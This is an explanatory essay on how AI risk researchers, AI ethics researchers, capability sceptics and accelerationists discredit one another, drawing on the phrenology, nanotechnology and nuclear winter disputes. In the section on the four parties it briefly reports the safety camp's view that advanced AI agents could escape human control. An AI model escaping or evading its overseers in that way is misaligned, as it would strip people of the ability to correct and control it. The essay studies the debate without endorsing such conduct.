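# How AI risk researchers and their critics discredit each other, and what it does to research, funding and policy

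## What is boundary work, and who are the parties to the dispute over AI risk?

Researchers, technology executives and officials disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some warn of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Others think this warning is speculative, is convenient for the companies that build AI, or draws attention away from present harms. Much of the disagreement is over evidence about how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and whether people could keep control of them. A good part of it is about the people arguing. Members of each side have told journalists, funders and legislators that their opponents serve an industry, follow an ideology or do not understand the subject, and so should not be listened to.

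The quarrel became widely visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes strong criticism of the letter from other researchers who work to reduce the harms of AI. They argued that it focused on speculative dangers and neglected damage the industry was already doing.

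People accepted as experts in such a dispute can gain grants, jobs and policy uptake, which means that legislators and government bodies adopt their group's ideas, people or vocabulary. Sociologists call drawing lines between real and false expertise "boundary work", an idea that grew out of a failure in philosophy.

### The search for a test of science

For more than two thousand years, philosophers looked for a feature that every science has and nothing else has. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, rejected every candidate. Aristotle's was certainty, which lasted until the nineteenth century, when most thinkers came to accept that any scientific theory may need correction. Their successors proposed "the scientific method" but could not agree on what it was. In the twentieth century Karl Popper proposed falsifiability: a theory is scientific if some possible observation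 would refute it. Laudan objected that this lets in nearly everybody, since astrologers and flat-Earthers pass if they name an observation, however improbable, that would change their minds. He also rejected the idea that scientific claims are the well-tested ones. Carpenters have convincing evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, and he thought it better than the evidence for many assumptions in cosmology.

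Laudan also noticed that philosophers used such tests as weapons in disputes already under way. Aristotle hoped to embarrass the physicians of the Hippocratic school, and Popper wanted to discredit Marx and Freud. Laudan advised dropping words like "pseudo-science" and asking what evidence and reasoning support any given claim.

Research on the demarcation problem waned after Laudan's paper but later revived, with what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* calls a renaissance of new approaches. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci observes that his colleagues still debate the question. It also matters for policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* points out that a government may rightly act against an environmental hazard on valid but insufficient evidence, and that this differs from acting against an alleged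 hazard for which no valid evidence exists. The two cases are especially hard to tell apart when the warning is about AI, because nobody can have observed the predicted catastrophe.

### Gieryn's question

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Gieryn set aside the philosophers' problem of what separates science from non-science. Schools were already drawing that line by teaching chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation was doing the same by funding physicists but not psychics. Gieryn asked how scientists persuade the public and politicians to draw the line in one place rather than another.

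Gieryn defines boundary work as the "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" in order to mark some intellectual activities as non-science. The characteristics may concern practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or the organisation of work. Calling a field empirical, disinterested or open only to people with the right training is boundary work if the description excludes a rival. Gieryn expected the same style of argument in disputes between disciplines, and between schools of thought within one discipline, which is closer to the situation in AI.

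He found that scientists use boundary work with one of three aims. The first is expansion, which means trying to take over territory from rivals. His example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who claimed for science an authority over nature that the clergy then held. The second is monopolization, which means expelling rivals as false experts. The third is protection of autonomy, which means keeping outsiders from controlling the field. For example, in 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produce basic knowledge and that the harmful leaks came from elsewhere, so controls on university research were misplaced.

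### The phrenologist and the anatomists

Gieryn's example of monopolization is the dispute over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenology was the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall's theory that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the size of an organ shows the strength of its faculty. Practitioners claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. The *Edinburgh Review* called the doctrine "trash, despicable trumpery" in 1803. The city's educated elite agreed, but the public regarded George Combe, the city's most vocal phrenologist, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820.

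Combe said that phrenology rested on experience like any other science, but his critics said it was too vague to be proved wrong. Francis Jeffrey saw no reason why the theory had an organ for the love of children and none for the love of horses. Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, but William Hamilton measured it and found it larger in women. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so a practised hand could judge a skull well enough by feel and Hamilton's figures were irrelevant. Hamilton thought this confirmed the objection, because a science of proportions with no fixed standard could not be tested.

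Hamilton and Combe argued just as hard over who should judge phrenology. Hamilton, a philosopher, challenged Combe to "produce a single practical anatomist" who would stake his reputation on it. Combe replied that the experts had already announced their contempt for phrenology and could no longer judge it impartially. He told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whom the authorities of their day had also rejected. Hamilton answered that an ignorant public could not follow the finer points.

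Combe believed that phrenology could settle religious and political questions and supply the true basis for Christianity. The anatomists also said that a man with such a mission could not weigh evidence dispassionately.

The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of Logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, the proper place for a scientific debate, rarely admitted the subject, and Combe failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Some of Gall's ideas still entered respectable physiological psychology, though Combe himself did not. Combe also had influence outside science, and he lobbied successfully for rehabilitation programmes in prisons. He argued that an examiner could feel prisoners' heads to identify their innate capacities, and that prisoners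 needed training for work that suited those capacities.

Phrenologists could not read character from bumps on the skull, and Hamilton had good arguments against them. The anatomists also had reputations to protect and a division of labour in the university that phrenology threatened, so finding an interest behind an attack does not show that the attack is wrong. Gieryn's evidence about motives is also weaker than his evidence about what people said. He writes that the anatomists "perhaps felt threatened" and that they "may have suffered losses" had Combe succeeded.

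Gieryn insists that boundary work need not involve bad faith. Tyndall told the clergy that science was empirical and useful, and told engineers that it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Science is all of these things, so a person can choose the description that serves their interests and still believe it.

### Explaining other people's errors

Combe's critics attributed his views to his religious mission and their own to the facts. This habit is very common among scientists. *Accounting for error*, a chapter of Gilbert and Mulkay's *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), draws on interviews with biochemists who had spent years disputing how cells make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. The main contender was the chemiosmotic theory, which its originator had defended against long opposition. The two sociologists collected every passage in which a scientist both called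 a colleague mistaken and explained how the mistake came about, and found 65 in 34 interviews. In 60 of them, the speakers presented their own view as coming straight from experiment and attributed the opponent's to prejudice, ambition, a strong personality or a failure to understand. At most five treated the two sides alike.

In asymmetric explanation, people attribute their own beliefs to evidence and their opponents' beliefs to money, psychology or ideology. Supporters of Spencer said that a distinguished opponent, "Gowan", was too attached to his own earlier work to make the effort to understand Spencer's theory. Gowan said that Spencer had spread his ideas through unrefereed, privately issued booklets, and that enthusiastic students had given the ideas "an aura of fact". Another opponent compared belief in the theory to religion. Gilbert and Mulkay remark that anyone who accepted all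 these accounts would have to conclude that virtually everybody in the field was incompetent.

One interview shows how the explanations come about. "Roberts" was unsure whether Spencer was right about the number of protons that cross a membrane for each molecule of ATP, so he prepared two explanations: Spencer's critics had rushed their experiments if Spencer was right, and Spencer's intuition had misled him if he was wrong. Roberts could not choose between them until he knew who was right. An explanation of this kind therefore cannot count as evidence on the scientific question, because the speaker derives it from a belief about the answer.

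The numbers come from retrospective interviews with scientists in one field. Gilbert and Mulkay found the same pattern in a letter and in a biochemist's historical article, but they call their conclusions about everyday scientific talk tentative.

David Bloor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, had already proposed a remedy in 1976. Under his principle of symmetry, investigators look for the same types of cause behind true beliefs and false ones. *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007) records his explanation that symmetry means "equal curiosity" about both, and does not imply that they are equally valid, as critics had assumed. Applied to AI, the principle would require anyone who attributes a company scientist's calm to a salary to ask whether a grant explains a risk researcher's alarm, but it would not settle which of the two is right.

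### Evidence or speaker

To distinguish criticism from delegitimization, which is an attack on a person's or group's right to be heard, we can check whether a statement addresses the evidence or the speaker. Hamilton's measurements addressed the evidence, as did Jeffrey's joke about horses, since a theory can never fail if its supporters can add or drop organs at will. The remarks about Combe's religious ambitions addressed Combe himself. Many statements do both, and each part then needs a separate answer.

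Facts about the speaker are fair evidence when the audience has to rely on testimony, and scientists rely on it more than they usually admit. In *The truth will out*, a chapter of Gilbert and Mulkay's book, a biochemist says that he chose between theories partly by his sense of "the honesty and capacity of one's colleagues". He adds that this guide is somewhat unreliable, because charm gets mixed up with competence.

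Legislators who hear about AI are in a weaker position than that biochemist. They cannot repeat the experiments, some of the relevant results are kept inside companies, and an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is largely a matter of judgement. They can therefore reasonably ask what a witness knows, how the witness's earlier forecasts turned out, and who pays the witness. The answers affect only how much weight the witness's word deserves, not the quality of a published experiment. Both sides should face the same questions, and the answers should be definite enough for an outsider to check, as a payment or a failed prediction is. Gilbert and Mulkay found that words like "naive" and "prejudiced", by contrast, had no precise meaning in their interviews, and that speakers withdrew them or stretched them as the conversation required.

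### The four parties

AI risk researchers, often called the AI safety camp, study or warn of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The camp's central belief, according to Bristow and colleagues, is that continued development will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. They trace the danger to the alignment problem, the difficulty of specifying what people want fully enough that a powerful system will not misinterpret it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist, and others argue that no method yet exists for ensuring that an AI's goals are compatible with human ones. Many in the camp have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and that has funded much of this research. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

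AI ethics researchers study harms that AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Their field grew out of work on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. They see these problems as fundamentally social, hold developers responsible for what they build, and consider the chance of an AI escaping control negligible for the foreseeable future. Many make the distraction claim that talk of future extinction takes attention and resources away from present harms.

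Capability sceptics dispute a premise of the argument about AI risk. They hold that AI is much less able, or will advance much more slowly, than its makers and the risk researchers say. They doubt that AI will soon do most economically useful work, and they doubted that the language models of the early 2020s, which some dismissed as "spicy autocorrect", were a real step forward. Events can test this position more directly than the others, and a sceptical judgement from 2023 was about far weaker systems than those of 2026.

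Accelerationists want AI developed fast and with little regulation, and they see warnings of catastrophe as an obstacle. Some use the name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*.

The last three parties all criticise the first but agree on little else. Accelerationists, like risk researchers, expect AI to become enormously powerful, while capability sceptics do not. AI ethics researchers want strong rules for AI companies, and Bristow and colleagues find that they and the risk researchers support many of the same policy proposals. AI ethics researchers and accelerationists have opposite politics, but both warn that fear of extinction invites regulatory capture, in which an industry or some of its firms shape rules to serve their own interests. The ethics researchers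 conclude that governments should regulate present harms, and the accelerationists conclude that governments should regulate less.

Some people belong to two parties. Emily Bender, a linguist, writes about the harms AI companies cause and also doubts the technology's abilities, so much that she puts "AI" in quotation marks. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes existential risk seriously but also calls for acceleration, specifically of defensive technologies, under the name "d/acc". Both the political left and right include people who take the danger seriously and people who do not.

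The usual names for the camps are open to dispute. Bristow and colleagues note that if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased police system is not a safety problem for the people it harms. "Short-term" makes concern with present harms sound shortsighted. Calling one camp "ethics" is not neutral either, because effective altruism is also a position in moral philosophy.

The same three writers trace many of the quarrels between risk and ethics researchers to one factual disagreement, about how likely AI is to escape control. These quarrels include whether people who voice that fear are acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has to explain why intelligent people devote their careers to it, and the easiest explanation is money or ideology. Someone who thinks the danger is large has the same difficulty explaining why others dismiss it. Both are reasoning as Roberts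 did about the protons, except that Roberts still thought both explanations possible.

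## Why did nanotechnology researchers disown the futurists who made their field famous?

American nanotechnology researchers were in a more awkward position than the Edinburgh anatomists, who owed phrenology nothing. The researchers had taken the name of their field, and some of the excitement that won it public money, from people they later wanted to disown.

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer then attached to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Engines of Creation*. The book proposed a molecular assembler, a machine that would build things by placing reactive molecules exactly where a design called for them. Living cells already contain machinery that assembles proteins, and Drexler argued that engineers would one day make far more general versions, including some that could copy themselves. He expected cheap goods without pollution, very long lives and the settlement of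 space. He also warned that self-copying assemblers might escape control and consume the living world, leaving only "grey goo". He thought the technology was inevitable and wanted society to prepare for it. Also in 1986, he and Christine Peterson founded the non-profit Foresight Institute to spread the idea.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) is the fullest history of what followed. Granqvist and Laurila interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and "futurists", their word for Drexler's circle. They also read 52 issues of the Foresight newsletter, 262 news and opinion items from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 press stories. Together, these documents cover 1986 to 2005. They warn that interviewees describe the past as neater than it was and that the newsletter's editors had a futurist slant. Their material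 from *Science* and Congress begins only in the early 1990s, so they have less evidence for their account of scientists' first reactions than for the rest of the history.

### Borrowing the excitement

Few scientists in the late 1980s had heard of Drexler's nanotechnology, and those who had generally thought it was science fiction. Politicians were more curious. When Drexler testified to Congress in 1992, Al Gore, then a senator, said, "I can't remember a panel that I have found more interesting," according to the newspaper Creative Loafing.

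Meanwhile, a second meaning of "nanotechnology" was spreading. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered money for nanotechnology defined purely by size, as making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Much existing physics and chemistry fit that definition. The Foresight newsletter complained about this "broader, British meaning", and Peterson later said that "wannabes looking for funding" picked up attractive terms and forced Foresight to invent new ones.

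Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had ties to both the researchers and the futurists. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. He acknowledged that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into nanotechnology, and gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. In June 1999 he told a congressional hearing, "We are about to enter a golden new era." Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who modelled Drexler's machines, testified at the same hearing.

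A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was a well-timed way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences. Congress was doubling the budget for biomedical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A physicist recalled "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler" by researchers who wanted the money. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. Its budget for fiscal 2004 was $961 million, according to *Physics Today*.

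### The break

Three months after Clinton's announcement, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had spoken at Foresight events, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nanotechnology and other new technologies could wipe out humanity, and that some research should stop. By November, Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist, was telling *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves "from the lunatic fringe". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about an escaped swarm of nanomachines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. A Canadian campaign group took up the futurists' fears in January 2003, and Prince Charles and others then voiced concern.

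The hostility began before Joy got involved. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, describes a highly critical 1996 article in *Scientific American* that likened Drexler's writing to the romances of Jules Verne and H.G. Wells. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* records several rounds of rebuttal. Granqvist and Laurila also cite Smalley's written testimony of 1999 among statements dismissing the futurist vision. But after January 2000 the researchers had much more to lose from a frightening story. They had just watched Europeans turn against genetically modified food, and they concluded that their funding depended on public acceptance.

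Smalley's motive is well documented. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported that he believed speculation about dangers threatened public support. In Gieryn's terms, the scientists had expanded into the futurists' territory and then tried to monopolize it.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley also had scientific objections, which he set out in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that a machine building something atom by atom must control both the atom it is placing and the neighbouring atoms that take part in the reaction, so it would need many tiny manipulators, or "fingers". The "fat fingers" problem is that these fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they will not all fit into so small a space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved may bond to the finger and not come off.

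Drexler answered in two open letters in 2003. Smalley replied to the first on 1 December of that year, in the exchange that Baum introduced. Drexler argued that assemblers have no such fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed to position whole reactive molecules. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing needs to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own chemical machinery, also work without fingers.

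Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot build anything that is unstable in it. He added that biology has never produced a silicon crystal, steel or copper. He concluded that an assembler with enzyme-like tools could make little beyond the materials of living things, and that any other assembler would need a kind of chemistry nobody had found.

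Drexler replied that his proposed factories contained no enzymes and no roaming nanobots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry machine, a process he called mechanosynthesis. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by holding the reactants in place, so that they seldom touched the wrong molecules. It would also speed up the wanted reaction by making the reactants collide repeatedly in the best alignment. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated that suitably chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer's switches.

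Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. For the right reaction, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. An enzyme controls the rest by surrounding the reactants with a large group of well-placed atoms. Smalley had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably without such help.

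The dispute depends on how long that list is. Drexler had the stronger argument in the first exchange, since his technical papers did not propose picking up single atoms. But his popular book was less precise and described machines that bond atoms together "adding a few at a time", so Smalley had not made up the idea he was attacking. Smalley's later objection is harder to answer. Drexler responded with theory, and neither man could cite an experiment that measured how many reactions mechanical positioning can control.

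### Scared children and straw men

Much of the exchange has no bearing on whether an assembler could work. Smalley told Drexler that he lived in "a pretend world", and that his failure to supply a working strategy showed he secretly agreed that the idea could not work. He then described a talk he had given to about 700 Houston schoolchildren, and said that nearly half of the 30 essays he had read by them assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, which may be true but is not evidence against assemblers.

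Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, a charge readers could check against the published designs. He also suggested that Smalley was protecting research funds. This was probably true, but Smalley's objection about sticky atoms could still be right.

Other people were ruder. F. Mark Modzelewski, president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief" and compared a Drexler ally's claims to a drunk's hallucinations, in emails quoted by a 2004 New Atlantis article sympathetic to Drexler. Hughes's *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, a partisan account from Drexler's side, says a speaker on a panel held by the Cato Institute, a think tank, described Foresight as a "religion".

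Editors also contributed to the quarrel. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied the 1 December exchange as a product of what they call "para-scientific" media, meaning publications with close ties to scientific journals that also seek other kinds of expert reader. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to define what belonged in the field. But Kaplan and Radin argue that people in these media also recruited the two men, because a polarised controversy attracts an audience, and so reduced many uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions. The magazine's billing of the feature as an exclusive in which two advocates "square off" over whether assemblers are physically possible fits their account. The letters contain some agreement, since both men thought that single-atom fingers would fail and that enzymes do precise chemistry. A yes-or-no question also leaves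 out what an engineer would want to know, such as which reactions would work and with what error rate.

### The study Congress dropped

Congress was still listening to the futurists in the spring of 2003. In April, Peterson testified to the House Science Committee about pollution-free molecular manufacturing, by then Drexler's name for building with assemblers. In May the committee sent the full House a bill, U.S. Congress' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), that would have ordered a study through the National Academy of Sciences. The reviewers were to seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, estimate when it might become commercial and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill 405 to 19, and AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) notes that the floor debate centred on possible effects on society.

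The final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), instead requires a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. The New Atlantis objected that the new wording made the study useless because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. It also reported that a NanoBusiness Alliance official had admitted to a journalist that the Alliance asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. Modzelewski ridiculed the idea of a "devious cabal". The report is second-hand and comes from an interested side, but the change in wording is visible in the two texts.

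The famous exchange between Drexler and Smalley cannot have caused it, because both chambers had voted by 20 November, but Smalley's earlier statements may have helped. In his second open letter, quoted in Salon (2003), Drexler conceded that Smalley's words had been "remarkably effective in changing how this issue is perceived". That December, a journalist concluded in the blog post *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003) that the government had already decided molecular manufacturing was "impossible and unworthy of study".

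The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and named no programme for molecular manufacturing. Oddly, Congress declined to ask whether anyone could build "self-replicating nanoscale machines", but kept a separate study of safeguards that was to cover them and their release into nature.

Futurists were absent from a large government workshop on nanotechnology and society that December, and Granqvist and Laurila find none at the post-2003 congressional hearings they studied. Foresight adjusted, and in January 2004 Peterson told members to expect more emphasis on beneficial uses. She and Drexler said they had to talk less about self-replication to be taken seriously. In 2005 the institute relaunched itself with the mission of ensuring "the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".

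### An open question

The study that Congress did order appeared as a chapter of the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee held a workshop in February 2005 and looked beyond self-assembly after all. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes its conclusion, which vindicated neither man. The committee found that the reliability of molecular manufacturing systems was very hard to predict and that there appeared to be no experiments that could support a prediction, and it called for such experiments.

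Drexler's supporters had trouble getting government money for experiments. Hughes says that officials refused to fund experiments without a feasibility study, and refused a feasibility study because there were no experiments. Some work continued. The papers that Foresight Institute (2007) collected for a technology roadmap include one on building diamond-like structures with scanning probes, fine-tipped instruments that can move single atoms. But nobody has built Drexler's nanobots, as Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* observes. That counts somewhat in Smalley's favour, though much less than the failure of a well-funded attempt would.

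It is hard to say how much of this neglect was due to the attacks. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a review by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says that doubtful feasibility may explain all of it. The review also blames the advocates for courting a popular audience before they had done much technical work and for being dismissive of mainstream chemistry, and says the chemists' boundary work may have been largely a result of this. Foresight had no federal grants to lose. The clearest losses were the feasibility study and the futurists' place at the hearings, and the loss of the study may have had more to do with one trade association's lobbying than with anything Smalley wrote.

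### What to expect elsewhere

If other fields behave like this one, researchers who raise money on a futurist vision will keep promising its benefits while disowning its dangers. López found that official nanotechnology texts used much the same storytelling devices as *Engines of Creation*, and a 1999 government brochure was titled "Shaping the World Atom by Atom". Scientists continued to promise a revolution after 2000.

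The break should also come when talk of the danger starts to threaten funding, whether or not there is new evidence. The chemistry behind Smalley's objections was already known in 1995, when he gave his first Foresight keynote.

Expelling futurists from a field will probably work better on officials than on the public. This is Granqvist and Laurila's main lesson for the theory of boundary work, which had tended to assume that scientists succeed in keeping outsiders out. A field that borrows a popular idea cannot control what novelists and campaigners do with it, and the idea of grey goo persisted after the futurists were no longer welcome in Washington. The people expelled also have reason to play down their own warnings, and the technical question may go untested because the only people eager to test it have lost their standing.

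This is one technology in one country, and its researchers could break with the futurists easily. Smalley could reject assemblers and keep working on carbon nanotubes, because he wasn't trying to build the dangerous machine. AI companies sell early versions of the systems that risk researchers warn about, so they cannot disown the danger as easily. AI risk researchers also have their own funders, so it is harder to cut off their funding than it was to cut off Drexler's.

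## How were the nuclear winter scientists and the first critics of AI discredited?

Nobody seriously tried to build Drexler's assembler, so his dispute with the chemists who rejected it was never tested. For two other disputes, there is now enough evidence to check whether the people who lost standing were the ones who were wrong. In the 1980s, a group of atmospheric scientists forecast that nuclear war would freeze much of the world, and opponents attacked their motives. In the 1960s, leading AI researchers ridiculed a philosopher who doubted their progress, and they later dismissed a rival method that now underlies most AI.

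### Smoke, sunlight and cold

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were calculating what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. Their model showed little damage because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones, according to *Nuclear winter*, a sociological study of the dispute (Martin, 1988). Crutzen and Birks then happened to think about smoke, and a quick calculation showed that smoke from burning forests and cities could block much of the sunlight. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated how this would affect temperatures and published the results in *Science* as *Nuclear winter* (1983), known as TTAPS after their initials. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was one of the best-known scientists on American television.

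Nuclear winter would begin with burning cities, which give off black, oily smoke. The soot absorbs sunlight but lets much of the Earth's own heat escape to space, so the ground cools. Rain washes out low-lying smoke within days or weeks, but smoke that a firestorm carries into the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. Hundreds of megatons of bomb tests had produced no such cooling because, as Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the tests were years apart, over deserts and coral atolls where there was little to burn.

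To estimate the smoke, the team multiplied the area set alight, the flammable material per unit of area, the fraction of that material that burns, and the fraction of the burned material that becomes smoke. Nobody knew any of these four quantities well. If each estimate were twice the true value, the total would be sixteen times too high. In the main scenario, 10,400 explosions with a combined yield of 5,000 megatons produced 225 million tons of smoke, and land in the Northern Hemisphere cooled to an average of about −23°C within weeks.

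The climate model was crude. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show how the oceans would warm the continents. It also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start, with no gaps for sunlight. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others raised the possibility of human extinction. Martin points out that they did so only in the summary and conclusion, and never explained how everyone would die. He suggests Tasmania as a counterexample because it has a mild ocean climate, hydroelectric power and many sheep.

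### Publicity before publication

The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper. On 30 October 1983 Sagan described it in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. A conference in Washington opened the next day, but *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December, so *Parade* readers could not check the numbers for nearly eight weeks. The organisers had hired a public relations firm, and the campaign cost $100,000, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine. The work had undergone some review, by almost 100 scientists at a meeting in April 1983.

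Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article by conceding that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. A few pages later he called rapid cuts in nuclear arsenals an "apparently inescapable conclusion". He also offered an asymmetric explanation for resistance to the finding before most of his critics had spoken. He attributed it to psychological denial, or to officials who would take the finding as a rebuke for the arms race.

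At the Washington conference the scientists tried to keep policy out of the discussion. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be destroying itself, Sagan replied that this was a policy question. When Nader pressed him, Sagan said that "Nation A", the attacker, would have "committed suicide" even if Nation B never fired back. Martin thinks that separating science from policy helped the scientists. They had no standing as strategists, but as long as they seemed to be reporting facts about the atmosphere, the strategists could not easily answer them. In Gieryn's terms this was expansion into the strategists' field, and it provoked the strategists.

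### Motives, credentials and disputed quotations

Reason's article called Sagan a "prophet of doom" and compared the publicity to stock-market manipulation. It also praised the study as a brilliant opening of a new field and gave several pages of technical criticism, much of it sound: smoke comes in patches, fires do not all start at once, rain removes soot, and the sea holds a lot of heat.

Russell Seitz, attached to Harvard's Center for International Affairs, went further in 1986, arguing in *The National Interest* and the *Wall Street Journal* that the team had chosen assumptions to get the result the peace movement wanted. He also quoted eminent physicists who despised the work, including Freeman Dyson, who had supposedly called it "an absolutely atrocious piece of science".

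Martin wrote to the physicists to check their quotations. Dyson did not believe he had ever said what was attributed to him. Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Victor Weisskopf, quoted as calling the science terrible, thought he might have said "unreliable", which was still his view.

The TTAPS team defended the peer review of their work, cited other studies that agreed with them, and attacked Seitz. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant "now dabbling in atmospheric physics" who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found this description inaccurate on several points, since Seitz had a Harvard appointment and had published peer-reviewed work.

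A 1983 internal study of the same question by scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, is evidence against the charge that the team predicted cold because of its politics. Portside (2024) quotes the study's findings that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. Nobody could plausibly accuse a weapons laboratory of working for the peace movement, though Livermore's scientists may have relied on some of the same crude assumptions as the team.

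Martin traces much of the quarrel to a disagreement about the burden of proof. The forecasters thought their job was to show that the worst case was possible, while the critics wanted the most likely case. Scientists who accepted every number in the paper could therefore still disagree about whether it was a public service or a distortion.

### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwaiti wells

The most damaging scientific criticism came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had helped develop the idea of nuclear winter. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, they used a three-dimensional model with oceans, seasons and rain. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) they found a much milder and shorter cooling and put the chance of a global apocalypse at "a vanishingly low level". They suggested calling it "nuclear autumn" instead. They argued entirely from evidence, and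 objected when others took their work as a refutation, because even a milder cooling during the growing season could ruin harvests far from the war.

Critics gladly quoted the new name, but improved models in the early 1990s again gave average land cooling of 10 to 20°C, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a literature review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

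In January 1991, as war with Iraq approached, Sagan and several colleagues warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might send enough smoke high into the air to damage farming across South Asia. Fred Singer, a physicist and long-standing critic, told a television audience that the smoke would stay low and rain out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Gulf went dark at noon and temperatures there fell, but little smoke rose high enough to last, and Asian harvests were not damaged. Aircraft measurements showed that the smoke was also less black than expected. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

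Singer's prediction about the Kuwait oil fires was much more accurate than Sagan's. The fires were still a poor test of nuclear winter, because separate wells do not create the single powerful updraught of a burning city. But they did show that Sagan had been too confident about how high smoke would rise, and the whole theory depends on that.

### Where the science stands

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when studies of a war between India and Pakistan predicted global cooling of about 1.25°C for several years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model as an earlier study and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about how much there is to burn in the target cities and whether a firestorm would form. Scientists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then ran a third study, which found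 more cooling than Los Alamos had but a quicker recovery than the earlier group had predicted.

Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the cooling. It found that scientists understand the climate effects fairly well but the fires much less well, and that many earlier studies had assumed wars far larger than present arsenals allow. Its own largest scenario uses 2,000 warheads. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) sums up the position with the subtitle "Scientists Are Divided".

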